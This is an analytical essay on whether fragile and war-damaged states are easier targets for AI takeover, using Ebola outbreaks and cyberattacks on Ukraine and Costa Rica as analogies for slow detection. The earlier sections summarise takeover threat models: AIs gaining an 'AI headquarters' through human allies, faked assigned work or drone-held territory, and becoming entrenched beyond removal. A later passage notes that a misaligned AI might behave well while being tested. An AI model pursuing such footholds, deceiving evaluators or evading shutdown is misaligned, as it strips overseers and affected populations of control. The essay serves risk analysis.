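# War-damaged and collapsing societies as targets for AI takeover

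## The claim and its terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain decisive power over people, who can no longer take it back. Scenarios usually begin in the countries that build the most advanced AI, above all the United States and China. A less common view is that a dangerous AI system would gain power more easily in countries weakened by war, economic collapse or political breakdown.

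The claim has two parts. The first is that a weakened state is less able to notice or respond to a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The second is that if the government or its foreign backers bring in AI to run or rebuild the country, that AI could become impossible to remove.

Either half of the claim can be true without the other, so evidence for one gives little support to the other. A country could be very bad at detection and never install any AI that poses a serious risk. A well-run country could put AI into every ministry, watch it closely, and still find after ten years that nobody remembers how to do the work without it.

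No AI takeover has happened yet, in a weak state or a strong one. The available material consists of a few arguments, most of them short, and a good deal of history about other things that got into weak states.

### The terms

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) mentions a case of misalignment that does not look sinister, in which a system won a game by exploiting glitches instead of playing it well. How much such behavior matters depends on what researchers call the system's affordances, meaning the information, permissions and powers that people give it when they put it to use. A chatbot that answers questions about welfare payments has few affordances. An AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools with little supervision, may have many, and an agent that can approve the payments has more.

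Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and found no consensus, even on whether people can regain control afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the term for cases with no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for recovery. Stix and colleagues propose a scale based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

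On that scale, an AI system that gained control of a ministry or port in one poor country would be a bounded loss of control. It could be terrible for the people who live there, but it would not be a takeover. To go further, the system would need a foothold, meaning resources such as territory, computers, workers or legal rights that an outside actor holds in a place and can use to gain more. It might also become entrenched. A system or authority is entrenched when it has become too hard to remove, or too useful for powerful people to give up.

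The other terms describe the victim. State capacity is a government's ability to gather information, raise revenue, enforce rules and deliver services across its territory. A fragile state has too little capacity or legitimacy to withstand shocks, and a failed state has lost central control altogether. *States of Fragility 2025*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines fragility more broadly. It uses the term for exposure to risk combined with too little resilience in a state, system or community to manage, absorb or mitigate that risk.

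In the chapter *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), the OECD rated 177 countries and territories and found high fragility in 43 of them and extreme fragility in another 18. About 2.1 billion people, a quarter of the world's population, live in those 61 places. The World Bank's list is narrower. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, by the bank's economists Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, counts 39 economies with a little over a billion people, and the World Bank's report of the same name adds that nearly three-quarters of them have carried the label for more than a decade. For most of these countries, weakness is the normal condition rather than a passing crisis.

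War and weakness are also distinct. Organised violence affected only 27 of the OECD's 61 places in 2023. After three years of conventional war on its own soil, Ukraine still had a medium-to-low fragility rating, and the OECD notes that its government's cybersecurity had improved. The World Bank's *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations* put Ukraine, Afghanistan and Somalia under conflict, and Venezuela and Timor-Leste under institutional and social fragility. Since July 2026 the Bank has published two separate lists. According to its *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence*, a country can appear on one, both or neither.

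"Weakened by war" can refer to two different dangers. One is that nobody in the government can see what is happening or enforce anything. Ukraine is a poor example of this, and Venezuela is a better one. Ukraine is the better example of the second danger, which is that people under fire will accept almost any tool that helps them survive.

### Heightened vulnerability and the AI headquarters

The idea that an AI catastrophe would come at a bad moment is older than the interest in weak states. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), describes a world that has handed more and more of its work to machine learning. Some of the resulting systems seek influence for its own sake. Training does not remove them, because scoring well in training helps them gain influence. For a long time they behave well because being useful brings them more influence, and people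 patch the small failures that occur. At some point society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has more to gain from what it would hold after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate.

Christiano expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to come during a "period of heightened vulnerability", such as a conflict between states, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that would be the first moment at which recovery is impossible and would supply the local shocks that start a cascade of failures. A few automated systems would malfunction in response to a shock and make it worse. Conditions would then move further from those the remaining systems were trained on, so more of them would fail, as would frightened people.

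This argument is not specific to weak states. If anything, it implies that they are at less risk, because the danger comes from dependence on automation, and a country with paper records and an unreliable power supply depends on it less. The argument's point about timing still applies to them.

The same post also describes a scenario without a crash, which is relevant to removal. As armies and bureaucracies automate, control comes to depend on a complicated system with many parts. One day leaders give an order and nothing happens, and their attempts to respond fail for the same reason. Christiano also argues that influence-seeking systems can be suppressed only while the suppressor has an advantage over them in knowledge or understanding. That applies to any government, but a state that cannot pay its auditors starts in a weaker position to detect such systems.

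Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, took up the objection that people could just switch the servers off. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes that there are a great many AIs, but not that they are cleverer than people. He supposes that training the first human-level system takes about 10^30 computing operations and that running it takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years of running time. The developer could therefore use the same amount of compute (the specialised chips AI systems need and the power to run them) to run several hundred million copies for a year each.

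All those copies sit in data centres that people could attack or shut down once they noticed what was happening. So the AIs need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property they control where they can run servers and factories undisturbed. He suggests several ways to get one. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or honest promises, could rent the servers and buy the land, so that everything officially belongs to people. AIs on a company's own servers could fake their assigned work and use the hardware for themselves. AIs that already operate drones could defend a piece of territory, or make a deal with a government to help them defend it. Once a headquarters exists, it might build up enough weapons and allies that outsiders hesitate to attack it, much as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The scale of the threat could remain ambiguous throughout.

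Karnofsky comes closest to describing a weak state in his half-sentence about the government in that deal. He does not say that the government would be poor or at war, or why it would agree.

One critic replied that the scenario leaves out geopolitics. If the great powers come to see a rival's lead in AI as a threat to their existence, governments will fund and direct the research and build hardened sites with their own power supply and an isolated, security-minded staff. People would then have knowingly given AI a headquarters before any AI had schemed to get one. The critic also doubted that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use in a year or two, because somebody has to organise them and new products still need prototypes, trials and regulatory approval. The critic still found a takeover plausible and thought that the conclusion could stand without such large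 numbers.

The geopolitical objection is a particular problem for the claim about weak states. According to this objection, a misaligned AI would be safest inside the security establishment of a great power, where the chips already are, so it would have little reason to seek out a country without a working police force.

### From small wars to loss of control

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, August 2026) made the connection to fragile states explicit. It covers civil wars, proxy wars and all other conflicts that are not between great powers, and it challenges the usual assumption that such wars matter far less for catastrophic risk than a war between great powers. Small wars might draw great powers into fighting each other, make catastrophic terrorism worse, and, most relevant to takeover, increase the expected harm from loss of control over advanced AI.

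The argument on loss of control has three pathways, the first of which is deployment pressure. A government at war is short of time and money, and it loses lives or ground when it delays. Making an AI system reliably aligned takes time and money too, and may reduce the system's speed or autonomy. So the government is tempted to skip some of that work before putting the system into military command, logistics or intelligence. A hastily deployed system is more likely to be misaligned, and a misaligned system can do more harm in these roles.

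Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on safety requiring some sacrifice. If developers learn to align systems with little sacrifice, the temptation to neglect safety goes away. The claim also depends on commanders fearing defeat more than they fear their own software. They might not, because a weapon that behaves unpredictably can lose a battle too, and an army under pressure may prefer a duller system that works. Kempkey and colleagues are unsure whether small wars add much to the pressure that ordinary competition between AI companies and countries will produce anyway.

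The next pathway is affordances, meaning the access and powers an AI system is given. Kempkey and colleagues think the case for this pathway is strongest in fragile states with prolonged conflict. A long war takes officials away from their jobs and breaks up the offices that supervise and correct important decisions. AI systems then look like a way to fill the gap in administration, intelligence and coordination. Access to military data and internal messages lets a misaligned system build a more accurate picture of its surroundings, and the power to issue commands lets it act on that picture. If it can also act without human approval, people may miss the warning signs and the bad behaviour may go on for a long time.

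Their counterargument is serious, and I would call it the best in the paper if they didn't describe it as even more speculative than the pathway.

AI could make a state harder to take over by keeping better records, helping offices coordinate and leaving less room for corruption. The effect depends largely on whether the AI helps officials to supervise or replaces them. Rules that require a person to review the AI's decisions would preserve the power to override bad ones, provided the state still has someone to review them.

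The last pathway is that failures are hard to detect and mitigate, for two reasons. First, leaders who believe that early use of AI will bring a decisive military advantage make commitments that are hard to reverse, because other infrastructure is built around them and failures may only appear years later. Second, a war with many parties brings together many different AI systems and human decision-makers. Failures can arise from how the systems interact even if no single system is misaligned, so an overseer who inspects them one at a time may find nothing wrong.

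Kempkey and colleagues divide the resulting trouble into three problems:

- The observability problem is that regulators and monitors lack reliable information about what AI systems are doing in a conflict zone.
- The attribution problem is that they see something wrong and cannot trace it to an AI system.
- The intervention problem is that they know the cause, and nobody has the uncontested jurisdiction, the physical access or the security to inspect the system or shut it down.

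War does not necessarily worsen all of these. Satellite imagery and AI-assisted analysis of public sources could make conflict zones easier to observe than they used to be. Intervention is probably the larger concern, since war splits up control over territory even if the territory is well observed.

The paper gives no numerical estimates. For great-power war and terrorism, it breaks the risk into factors, such as the rate of attempts multiplied by the rate of success and the severity, and judges whether each factor rises or falls. It does not do this for loss of control, arguing that it would give false precision, and instead rates the pathways in words for plausibility, novelty and severity. It calls the loss-of-control hypothesis the most speculative of the three and a priority for further work. All of this depends on governments and armed groups outside the great powers first getting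 AI capable enough to be dangerous, and the paper does not forecast when that will happen.

That caution seems right, because there is little direct evidence on how conflict affects loss of control. The recent incidents that Kempkey and colleagues cite come from reports by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, two well-funded bodies in stable countries. Two reports are not enough to tell whether the danger lies where the advanced systems are or whether incidents are found where somebody is paid to look for them.

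The argument also has a gap. The lock-in that Kempkey and colleagues describe comes from the hope of winning a war, but the claim about removal also covers systems that arrive after the fighting has stopped, when donors want the payroll and the land registry working again. There is less urgency around those systems and, at least in principle, more scrutiny.

### Countries that cannot police AI

Abungu and colleagues consider the subject from the perspective of the countries concerned, in a paper published by the Canadian think tank CIGI in December 2024. The paper covers the Global South, which they count as more than 130 countries, and describes vulnerabilities that many of these countries share, including weak state institutions, recurring armed conflict and high trust in technology. Misalignment is one of the paper's six risks, alongside economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship,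 manipulation and the subordination of local cultures.

Misalignment is also the risk they tie least to those vulnerabilities. They say a misaligned AI could cause mass death anywhere, and that this would be especially unjust in countries that neither built the technology nor gained much from it. They do not argue that the disaster would start in those countries.

Their remarks on oversight are more useful for the claim. As of late 2024, they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society, which they attributed to a lack of expertise and money and an endless list of other priorities. This is evidence of the observability problem, at least at that time. They also describe a form of the intervention problem that a better regulator would not solve. The data centres that run an AI service may be in another country, so a government that sees the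 danger may have nothing within its borders to switch off. If it blocks the service instead, people can still reach it through a virtual private network.

Two points in the paper suggest why an AI system might not be removed. First, surveys it cites found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries, and in Brazil people trusted AI a good deal more than they understood it. People who trust a system are unlikely to press for its removal. Second, according to its discussion of dictatorship, an autocrat may prefer AI to human enforcers, so long as he can control it, because it is less likely to disobey an order out of conscience. A ruler who has come to depend on such a system has strong reasons to keep it, whatever his subjects or foreign donors think.

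The Global South, though, is a far wider category than the OECD's 61 fragile places. It includes many states with competent ministries, so a claim about the average member may understate the problem in South Sudan and overstate it in Brazil.

### Four questions

There is no AI takeover to study, so a test of the claim has to rely on cases where other outsiders met weak states: viruses, firms, gangs, rebels, foreign administrators and ordinary software. None of these is a misaligned AI, and most of them cannot plan, copy themselves onto new machines or work in secret across a hundred countries at once. But the cases do involve real weak states, and four questions make it possible to compare how those states fared.

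A long delay in recognizing a takeover attempt supports the claim only if a stronger state would have recognized it sooner. The reason for the delay also matters, because better sensors help if people missed the signs but do little if people saw them and blamed the wrong cause.

If a weak state's government can't shut down an AI that is attempting a takeover, someone outside the country may be able to. This could be a powerful ally or a foreign company through which the state's essential services run.

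Freedom from interference is of little use to an AI system that has no chips or electricity to run on. Some writers expect AI-enabled coups to happen first in developing countries, but an outsider that takes over an easy target still has to gain something it can use elsewhere.

**Could anyone undo the arrangement?** Answering this requires identifying who would have paid to remove it and who would have lost from its removal. An arrangement can last because a country cannot function without it or because a few influential people benefit from it, and each case needs a different remedy.

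## Ebola in states weakened by war

Ebola is an often fatal viral disease that spreads through direct contact with the blood and other body fluids of people who are ill with or have died of it. Symptoms appear two to 21 days after infection, and people are usually not infectious before then. The early signs are fever, headache and muscle pain, which across much of tropical Africa could equally be signs of malaria. Health workers can end an outbreak without a vaccine if they isolate the patients and check daily on everyone the patients touched, but they first have to detect the disease.

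Ebola is the best-measured case for the part of the claim about noticing and responding. The virus copies itself, it has struck several countries damaged by war, and researchers can later estimate when it arrived and how long people took to recognise it.

### West Africa, 2013 to 2016

In December 2013 a small boy died in Meliandou, a village in Guinea. On 24 January 2014, according to *Understanding Ebola*, the head of the village health post told district officials about five quickly fatal cases of severe diarrhoea. The officials who investigated thought it was cholera, which is common there, and bacteria in the patients' samples appeared to confirm this. On 1 February an infected relative of the boy reached Conakry, the capital, and started several new chains of infection. The health ministry issued its first alert, about an unidentified disease, on 13 March. The World Health Organization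 (WHO) began to investigate the same day and suspected Lassa fever, another viral disease of the region.

Dixon and Schafer reported in *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak* (2014) that 15 of 20 samples tested positive for Ebola at the Institut Pasteur in Lyon, France. *Epidemiology of Ebolaviruses from an Etiological Perspective* dates the identification to 21 March. Accounts of the boy's illness and death give dates from early to late December, so the virus had been spreading for 12 to 15 weeks by then. For the last eight of those weeks, officials knew that people in Meliandou were dying but had not identified the cause, which makes this mostly an attribution problem in the terms that Kempkey and colleagues use for AI.

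The epidemic continued after its cause was known. Liberia had found 12 cases by 9 April, then none for the rest of that month and most of May, and it seemed to have contained the disease. According to *Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease from Exotic Infection to Global Health Priority*, a traveller from Sierra Leone died in northern Liberia on 25 May, and within days there were new cases in the capital. Sierra Leone's first case was a woman who had stayed in the boy's home and died in early January. *Managing emerging transnational public health security threats* notes that investigators identified her only in retrospect, and the country reported no cases until May. Its capital region did not give official notice of Ebola until 12 July, although *Epidemiology of Ebola Virus Disease in the Western Area Region* reports that later checks found cases there dating from around May.

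By 18 June the three countries had 528 cases and 337 deaths, already the largest Ebola outbreak on record. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 20 weeks after the laboratory result. When the epidemic ended in 2016 it had caused 28,652 cases and 11,325 deaths.

Before the outbreak the three countries had only one or two doctors for every 100,000 people. The epidemic then killed 518 of the 898 health workers who reported symptoms.

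Liberia fought two civil wars between 1989 and 2003, and Sierra Leone fought one from 1991 to 2002. Guinea had coups and political violence but no recent civil war. It had the largest population of the three but the fewest Ebola cases, with 3,811 compared to more than 10,000 in Liberia and more than 14,000 in Sierra Leone. That fits the idea that war damage makes an outbreak worse. But the virus also spread in Guinea for three months before anyone identified it. Three poor countries are too few to separate the effects of war from those of poverty, and a village clinic without a laboratory would probably have missed Ebola whether or not the country had been through a war.

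### Congo, 2025 and 2026

The Democratic Republic of the Congo has more experience of Ebola than any other country, and in 2025 it contained an outbreak within one health zone, the basic district of its health service. The first known patient entered hospital on 20 August in that zone, Bulape, which is in Kasai province, well away from the war in the east. The government declared an outbreak 15 days later. On 5 October health workers saw 98.6% of the 1,985 contacts they were following, according to WHO's *The External Situation Report N°04 on the Ebola virus disease outbreak* (2025). The outbreak ended after 64 cases and 45 deaths.

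The next outbreak began in Ituri, an eastern province where more than 270,000 displaced people were living. By 29 November 2026 the WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths in Congo, according to Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026). Among Ebola outbreaks, only the West African epidemic has killed more people.

Local officials began to worry in mid-April that the deaths in Ituri might be from Ebola, and on 30 April a laboratory in the provincial capital, Bunia, tested the first samples. The results were negative. According to WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026), the laboratory used GeneXpert, an automated machine on which Congo's Ebola surveillance depended, and the machine could not detect Bundibugyo, the rare species of the virus that these patients had. Further samples also tested negative. On 14 May the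 national laboratory in Kinshasa, hundreds of miles away, used a broader test and found an ebolavirus in eight of 13 samples.

*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the delay from public documents. It counts 20 days from the first known symptoms, on 24 April, to the Kinshasa result, and one more day to the official declaration. WHO (2026) called this a "four-week detection gap", although its own dates are 19 days apart. The paper counts only six days from the official alert on 8 May to the result, but this makes the response look faster than it was, because the Bunia laboratory had tested for Ebola more than a week before that alert.

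The first known symptoms are also a poor guide to when the outbreak began. Scientists can compare the genomes of virus samples to estimate when their last common ancestor lived. *Ebola caused by Bundibugyo virus, 2026* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) summarises an analysis of 139 Congolese genomes that dates that ancestor to around mid-March, with a range from about February to April. Investigators have also looked at a February funeral that more than 80 people attended, but *Ebola may have been spreading in DRC weeks before it was detected* (The Standard, 2026) stresses that nobody has established it as the source. On these estimates, the virus probably spread for about two months, and possibly three, before anyone identified it. That delay may be shorter than Guinea's in 2014, but not by much, even though the DRC had dealt with 16 earlier outbreaks.

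Once a laboratory had correctly identified the virus, the response moved much faster than in 2014. Scientists published the first near-complete genomes on 18 May. The WHO's director-general declared an international emergency within three days of the Kinshasa result. He was the first director-general to do so without consulting experts beforehand, according to Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026).

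The mistake in Bunia had a precedent. In 2007, during the first known Bundibugyo outbreak, tests for the ebolaviruses then known also came back negative, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses*. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that the science to detect the virus had existed for years, but there was no means of getting it to patients quickly. Reuters reported that medical staff at first failed to send negative samples on for further testing. Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026), in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*, found four earlier clusters of illness in the region resembling viral haemorrhagic fever. In each case a team investigated, the first tests were negative, and no one publicly reported a cause. The clusters may have been unrelated to Bundibugyo, but they suggest that a negative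 test tends to end an investigation when it should lead to a different test.

The war explains less of the delay than one might expect, since a machine that looks for the wrong species would give the same negative result in a peaceful province. The WHO blamed the delay on health workers' low suspicion of Ebola and on other infections in the area that masked it. It also said that the conflict restricted surveillance teams and made it hard to move samples safely, which matters when the right test is in Kinshasa. Some experts pointed to cuts in foreign health funding, though the WHO's director-general said in May that it was too early to tell. The success in Kasai does not show how much the war mattered, because Kasai had less fighting but also faced the familiar species, for which there was a test and a licensed vaccine.

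### What a delay costs

If a threat doubles in size every three weeks and goes unnoticed for twelve weeks, it doubles four times and is sixteen times larger when somebody finds it than it was at the start. In general, a delay of T multiplies the size of a threat with doubling time D by 2^(T/D).

A doubling time of three weeks is close to that in West Africa, where cases rose from 49 in late March 2014 to 528 by 18 June, doubling about every 25 days. More cases also mean more work to stop the disease. In late May 2026 Congo had about 21 listed contacts for each confirmed case, on Akem and Oben's figures. At that rate, with one patient, health workers have to check on 21 people every day for three weeks, and with sixteen patients, about 340.

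A stronger state that noticed the same threat after nine weeks would find it at eight times its original size, half of what the weak state faces. The benefit of noticing three weeks earlier depends on how fast the threat grows. If it doubled every day, three weeks of growth would multiply it by about two million, though it would hit some other limit long before then.

The same calculation applies to the delay caused by the wrong test in Bunia. The genome analysis that Pačes and Liegertová summarise estimates a doubling time of 11.7 days, with a plausible range of 6.8 to 17.5. At that rate, an outbreak grows to about 2.3 times its size in the two weeks between the first negative result and the correct one, or 1.7 to 4.2 times across the range. This assumes that the virus spread as fast in early May as it did over the whole sampling period, which ended in late June.

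Real outbreaks grow less steadily than the formula predicts. WHO experts suspected that many people had caught the virus early on at a single funeral or health facility. Modellers at Imperial College London, whose work Akem and Oben cite, estimated that 400 to 800 people in Congo might have had the disease by 17 May, when laboratories had confirmed only a handful of cases. If the outbreak had started with one person in mid-March, cases would have had to double about once a week to reach those numbers, so either the virus spread unusually fast at first or the outbreak started earlier.

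### Countries that stopped it

In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in Africa. The outbreak there ended after 20 cases and eight deaths. Nigeria already had an emergency centre for its campaign against polio, and the government used the centre's staff and methods to trace Ebola contacts. Nigeria was a weak state at the time, with an insurgency by Boko Haram in the north-east and poor public services in many places, but the polio centre worked well enough to help contain the outbreak.

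Uganda stopped its 2026 outbreak at 20 confirmed cases and two deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious-disease specialists. Kenya had nine cases by 20 October, and WHO's *Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (2026) reports that eight of the patients were known contacts of the first, with no sign of wider spread.

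These good results show that Uganda and Nigeria responded well to a threat that others had already identified, but they are little evidence of how well either country detects one. By July 2014 Nigeria, like the rest of the world, knew that Ebola was spreading in West Africa. In 2026 Uganda's first patient was in a private hospital in Kampala from 11 May until he died on 14 May. Doctors learned that he had Bundibugyo only when a laboratory tested a stored sample, a day after the virus had been identified in Kinshasa. Ugandan hospitals had missed it at the bedside, much as Congolese hospitals had.

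Specialists disagree about how much danger failing states pose to outsiders, according to an American Academy of Arts and Sciences overview of civil wars. Some doubt that they pose much, while others cite disease as a case where they do. The damage from the Congolese outbreak stayed mostly local. By late November 2026 it had killed more than 6,000 people in Congo but caused only about 30 cases in other countries, not counting patients flown out for treatment. Overwhelming a weak province does not necessarily make a virus more dangerous to a stronger neighbour. In 2014, though, Ebola spread from Guinea to Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had been weakened by civil war.

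### Fighting and the response

From 2018 to 2020, the Zaire species of Ebola spread through Ituri and neighbouring North Kivu. The responders were experienced and had an effective vaccine, but armed groups and angry residents attacked treatment centres and health workers hundreds of times. Nearly 2,300 people died.

Wells, Pandey and colleagues (2019), in *The exacerbation of Ebola outbreaks by conflict in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, tried to measure how the violence had affected the epidemic. They combined a timeline of conflict events from April 2018 to June 2019 with case counts in a model of how the disease spread. The model let the speed of isolation and the effect of vaccination change after violent events, and both did. The results indicated that conflict had reversed a decline in the epidemic.

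Kraemer, Pigott and colleagues (2020) found a weaker link between conflict and Ebola in *Dynamics of conflict during the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo 2018–2019*. They mapped all recorded conflict events across the affected health zones. Over the whole outbreak, zones with more conflict per person tended to have more Ebola per person, with a correlation of 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. Across two-week periods, they found no significant link between the number of conflict events and the number of people each patient infected.

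The two results are compatible if the kind of violence matters more than the amount. A distant skirmish between militias may not disrupt vaccination, while an attack on a treatment centre can stop work across a town. Other features common to conflict zones, such as bad roads or long-standing hatred of the government, could also explain the correlation.

The evidence from the 2026 outbreak is anecdotal. In November, heavy fighting trapped health workers in a maternity ward for more than 24 hours, and the WHO temporarily moved its Ebola team out of the Mongbwalu area, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democratic Republic of Congo's confirmed Ebola cases top 12,000* (2026). Little more than a week earlier, a joint statement by UN and African agencies had listed Mongbwalu among the places where the response had brought Ebola under control. Even a response that is succeeding in a war zone can quickly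 lose access to the area.

That statement, which allAfrica published as *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), also describes detection six months into the outbreak. Congo had gone from two laboratories able to test for the virus to more than two dozen, but two-thirds of confirmed deaths were still happening outside treatment centres. The agencies took this as a sign that health workers were finding infections too late. Testing equipment was no longer the main obstacle by then. The remaining obstacles included fighting and the reluctance of sick people to come forward.

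### Trust and compliance

On 21 May 2026, six days after the declaration, people set fire to two Ebola treatment tents at Rwampara Hospital while six patients were being treated there. Some residents believed that treatment centres injected people with the disease, according to HealthDay's *Ebola Infections Climb, Could Take Year To Contain, Health Officials Say* (2026). The rumour was false, but people had some reason to avoid the clinics. Akem and Oben cite early inspections in which one local health centre scored 7% for following infection-control rules and Mongbwalu's main hospital scored 34%. Four health workers at that hospital had died within four days.

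Blair, Morse and Tsai (2017), in *Public health and public trust*, studied distrust during the West African epidemic with a representative survey of Monrovia, the Liberian capital. Residents with little trust in the government took fewer precautions at home, were less likely to obey limits on gatherings, and were less supportive of the safe burial of infected bodies. They understood the symptoms and routes of infection as well as everyone else, so more information might not have helped. Trust in international aid organisations was not associated with compliance, which suggests that foreigners may not be able to stand in for a discredited state. The survey cannot show that distrust caused the behaviour. People who had suffered hardship in the epidemic also trusted the government less, so distrust may have resulted from hardship as well as contributed to it.

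An experiment in Sierra Leone, designed before Ebola was a concern there, gives firmer evidence. *Building Resilient Health Systems* (Christensen, Dube and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment, which tested ways to improve ordinary health care. It covered 254 government-run clinics, according to a summary, also titled *Building Resilient Health Systems*, by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. Clinics were randomly assigned to one of two programmes or to carry on as before. One programme brought residents and clinic staff together to monitor the service, and the other offered staff non-monetary awards.

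Then the epidemic came. The programmes raised the reporting of Ebola cases by 62% and significantly reduced deaths from the disease.

Christensen and colleagues tested three explanations for the rise in reported cases. The programmes might have spread the disease by drawing people into clinics, improved official surveillance, or made patients more willing to report symptoms and seek care. The evidence fitted the last of these. People had come to think better of their clinic before the outbreak, and they went to it when they fell ill. In the published version, Christensen and colleagues add that the care itself, as well as its reputation, seems to have improved under community monitoring.

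Because the programmes were assigned at random, this is stronger evidence than the Monrovia survey or any comparison between countries. It also suggests that the claim about weak states is too fatalistic. Sierra Leone was still poor, short of doctors and only a decade out of a civil war, yet two modest programmes made a large difference to what its health service could detect.

### A threat that hides

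Ebola killed people visibly in both Meliandou and Ituri, and the standard test missed the Bundibugyo virus only because its genes differ from the ones the test detects. A misaligned AI that knew how people tested it might deliberately behave well during the test, and it would not have to do any visible damage while it gained access. Such a system could probably go unnoticed for longer than Ebola did.

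The Ebola comparison may also overstate how much outsiders can help. Guinea relied on scientists in Lyon, and Ituri on scientists in Kinshasa, who knew this family of viruses and could identify it in a blood sample. Nobody has a comparable test for misalignment, and even rich AI companies were slow to notice some of their own agents' intrusions in 2026. If strong states cannot recognise the threat either, weak ones are at less of a disadvantage than the claim implies. However, an AI service leaves records on its operator's servers, so a company abroad might spot a problem that the ministry using the system could not.

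Trust in AI might even have the opposite effect. In Sierra Leone, people who trusted their clinic helped it find Ebola. The surveys that Abungu and colleagues cite measure trust in AI itself, and a clerk who trusts the software that calculates pensions is less likely to report that the pensions look wrong.

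## Low digitization in Ukraine's power grid, Costa Rica and Somalia

Software has little to take over in a state that keeps its records on paper and operates its power lines with manual switches. If Christiano is right about the danger of automation, the same poverty that slowed the detection of Ebola in Guinea might protect a country from a misaligned AI.

Low digitization leaves fewer systems to attack, but it could also make a country less safe. A state without computer logs, which record who connected and what they changed, or without staff to read them, is less able to notice an intruder. It also has more to gain from accepting an outsider's system, because it has nothing comparable of its own.

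### Manual switches in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. This was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power outages, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) by E-ISAC, through which North American power companies share security information. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia.

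The distributors' engineers could open or close a breaker, the switch that connects a line to the supply, by sending a command over a network. The attackers got into those networks and sent the commands themselves. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). Company staff reported that the attacks on the three distributors came within 30 minutes of each other, according to a US government alert held by the National Security Archive. At one company the attackers also flooded the customer-service centre with calls so that nobody could report the outage, NDTV reported.

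The distributors restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, which in effect disconnected the infected computers from the grid, according to Insurance Journal (2016). Staff had to do some of this at the substations because the hackers had also infected the control equipment's built-in software (firmware), according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre linked to NATO.

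Manual operation helped because someone standing next to a breaker can close it and restore power, whatever the control room's screens show. This works only if the equipment has a manual control and the company has enough people nearby who know how to use it. Manual operation is also a poor way to run a grid for long, and the distributors were still working under constraints after power returned.

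Ukraine's grid already had remote control in 2015, before the country put much of its government online. Remote control made this attack possible, but crews could also work the grid by hand, which let them restore power sooner. A rich country can have the same fallback if it keeps the manual switches and trains crews to use them.

Manual switches did not help anyone notice the intruders. CyOTE traces the groundwork to deceptive emails that probably gave the attackers their first access. The emails were sent as early as May 2014, 19 months before the power went out. Destructive programs then erased much of the companies' data and slowed the investigation, according to eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber-attack*. Ukraine was at war in its east for nearly all of those 19 months, but there is no similar attack on a peaceful country's grid for comparison, so it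 is unclear whether the war delayed detection.

### Digitized ministries in Costa Rica

Costa Rica is a stable country whose government had moved much more of its work onto computers. In the week of 10 April 2022, a Russia-based gang called Conti began probing the finance ministry's systems, according to QCostarica. Conti used ransomware, software that typically locks a victim's files until they pay. The attack hit the ministry on 18 April. The treasury lost its network and had to work by hand, according to MSSP Alert's *Costa Rica Ransomware Attack*.

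The attack damaged the digital tax service and the customs systems, and the ministry postponed the tax filing deadline. The outgoing president refused to pay a reported $10 million ransom. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency on 8 May, the day he took office, according to The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022). On 31 May another gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund. The fund had to turn off all its critical systems, including the country's digital health records, according to Wikipedia's *2022 Costa Rican ransomware attack*.

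The disruption therefore lasted weeks, while Ukraine's power cut had lasted hours. The treasury was still working by hand when Chaves declared the emergency, 20 days after the attack, and the health records went offline more than three weeks after that. Halcyon's *Conti attacks Ministerio de Hacienda* estimates that the country's commerce lost $38 million a day. Over those 20 days alone, that would come to $760 million, or 76 times the ransom. Halcyon sells ransomware protection, so the figure warrants some caution.

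Costa Rica also fell back on manual work, but it helped much less than in Ukraine. When Ukraine's control software failed, the breakers and power lines were still in place. A tax office's software holds the records themselves, so when it fails, clerks may no longer know who owes what. Paper files can burn or go missing, but hackers in Russia can't lock them remotely. The case for staying on paper is therefore stronger for records than for power grids.

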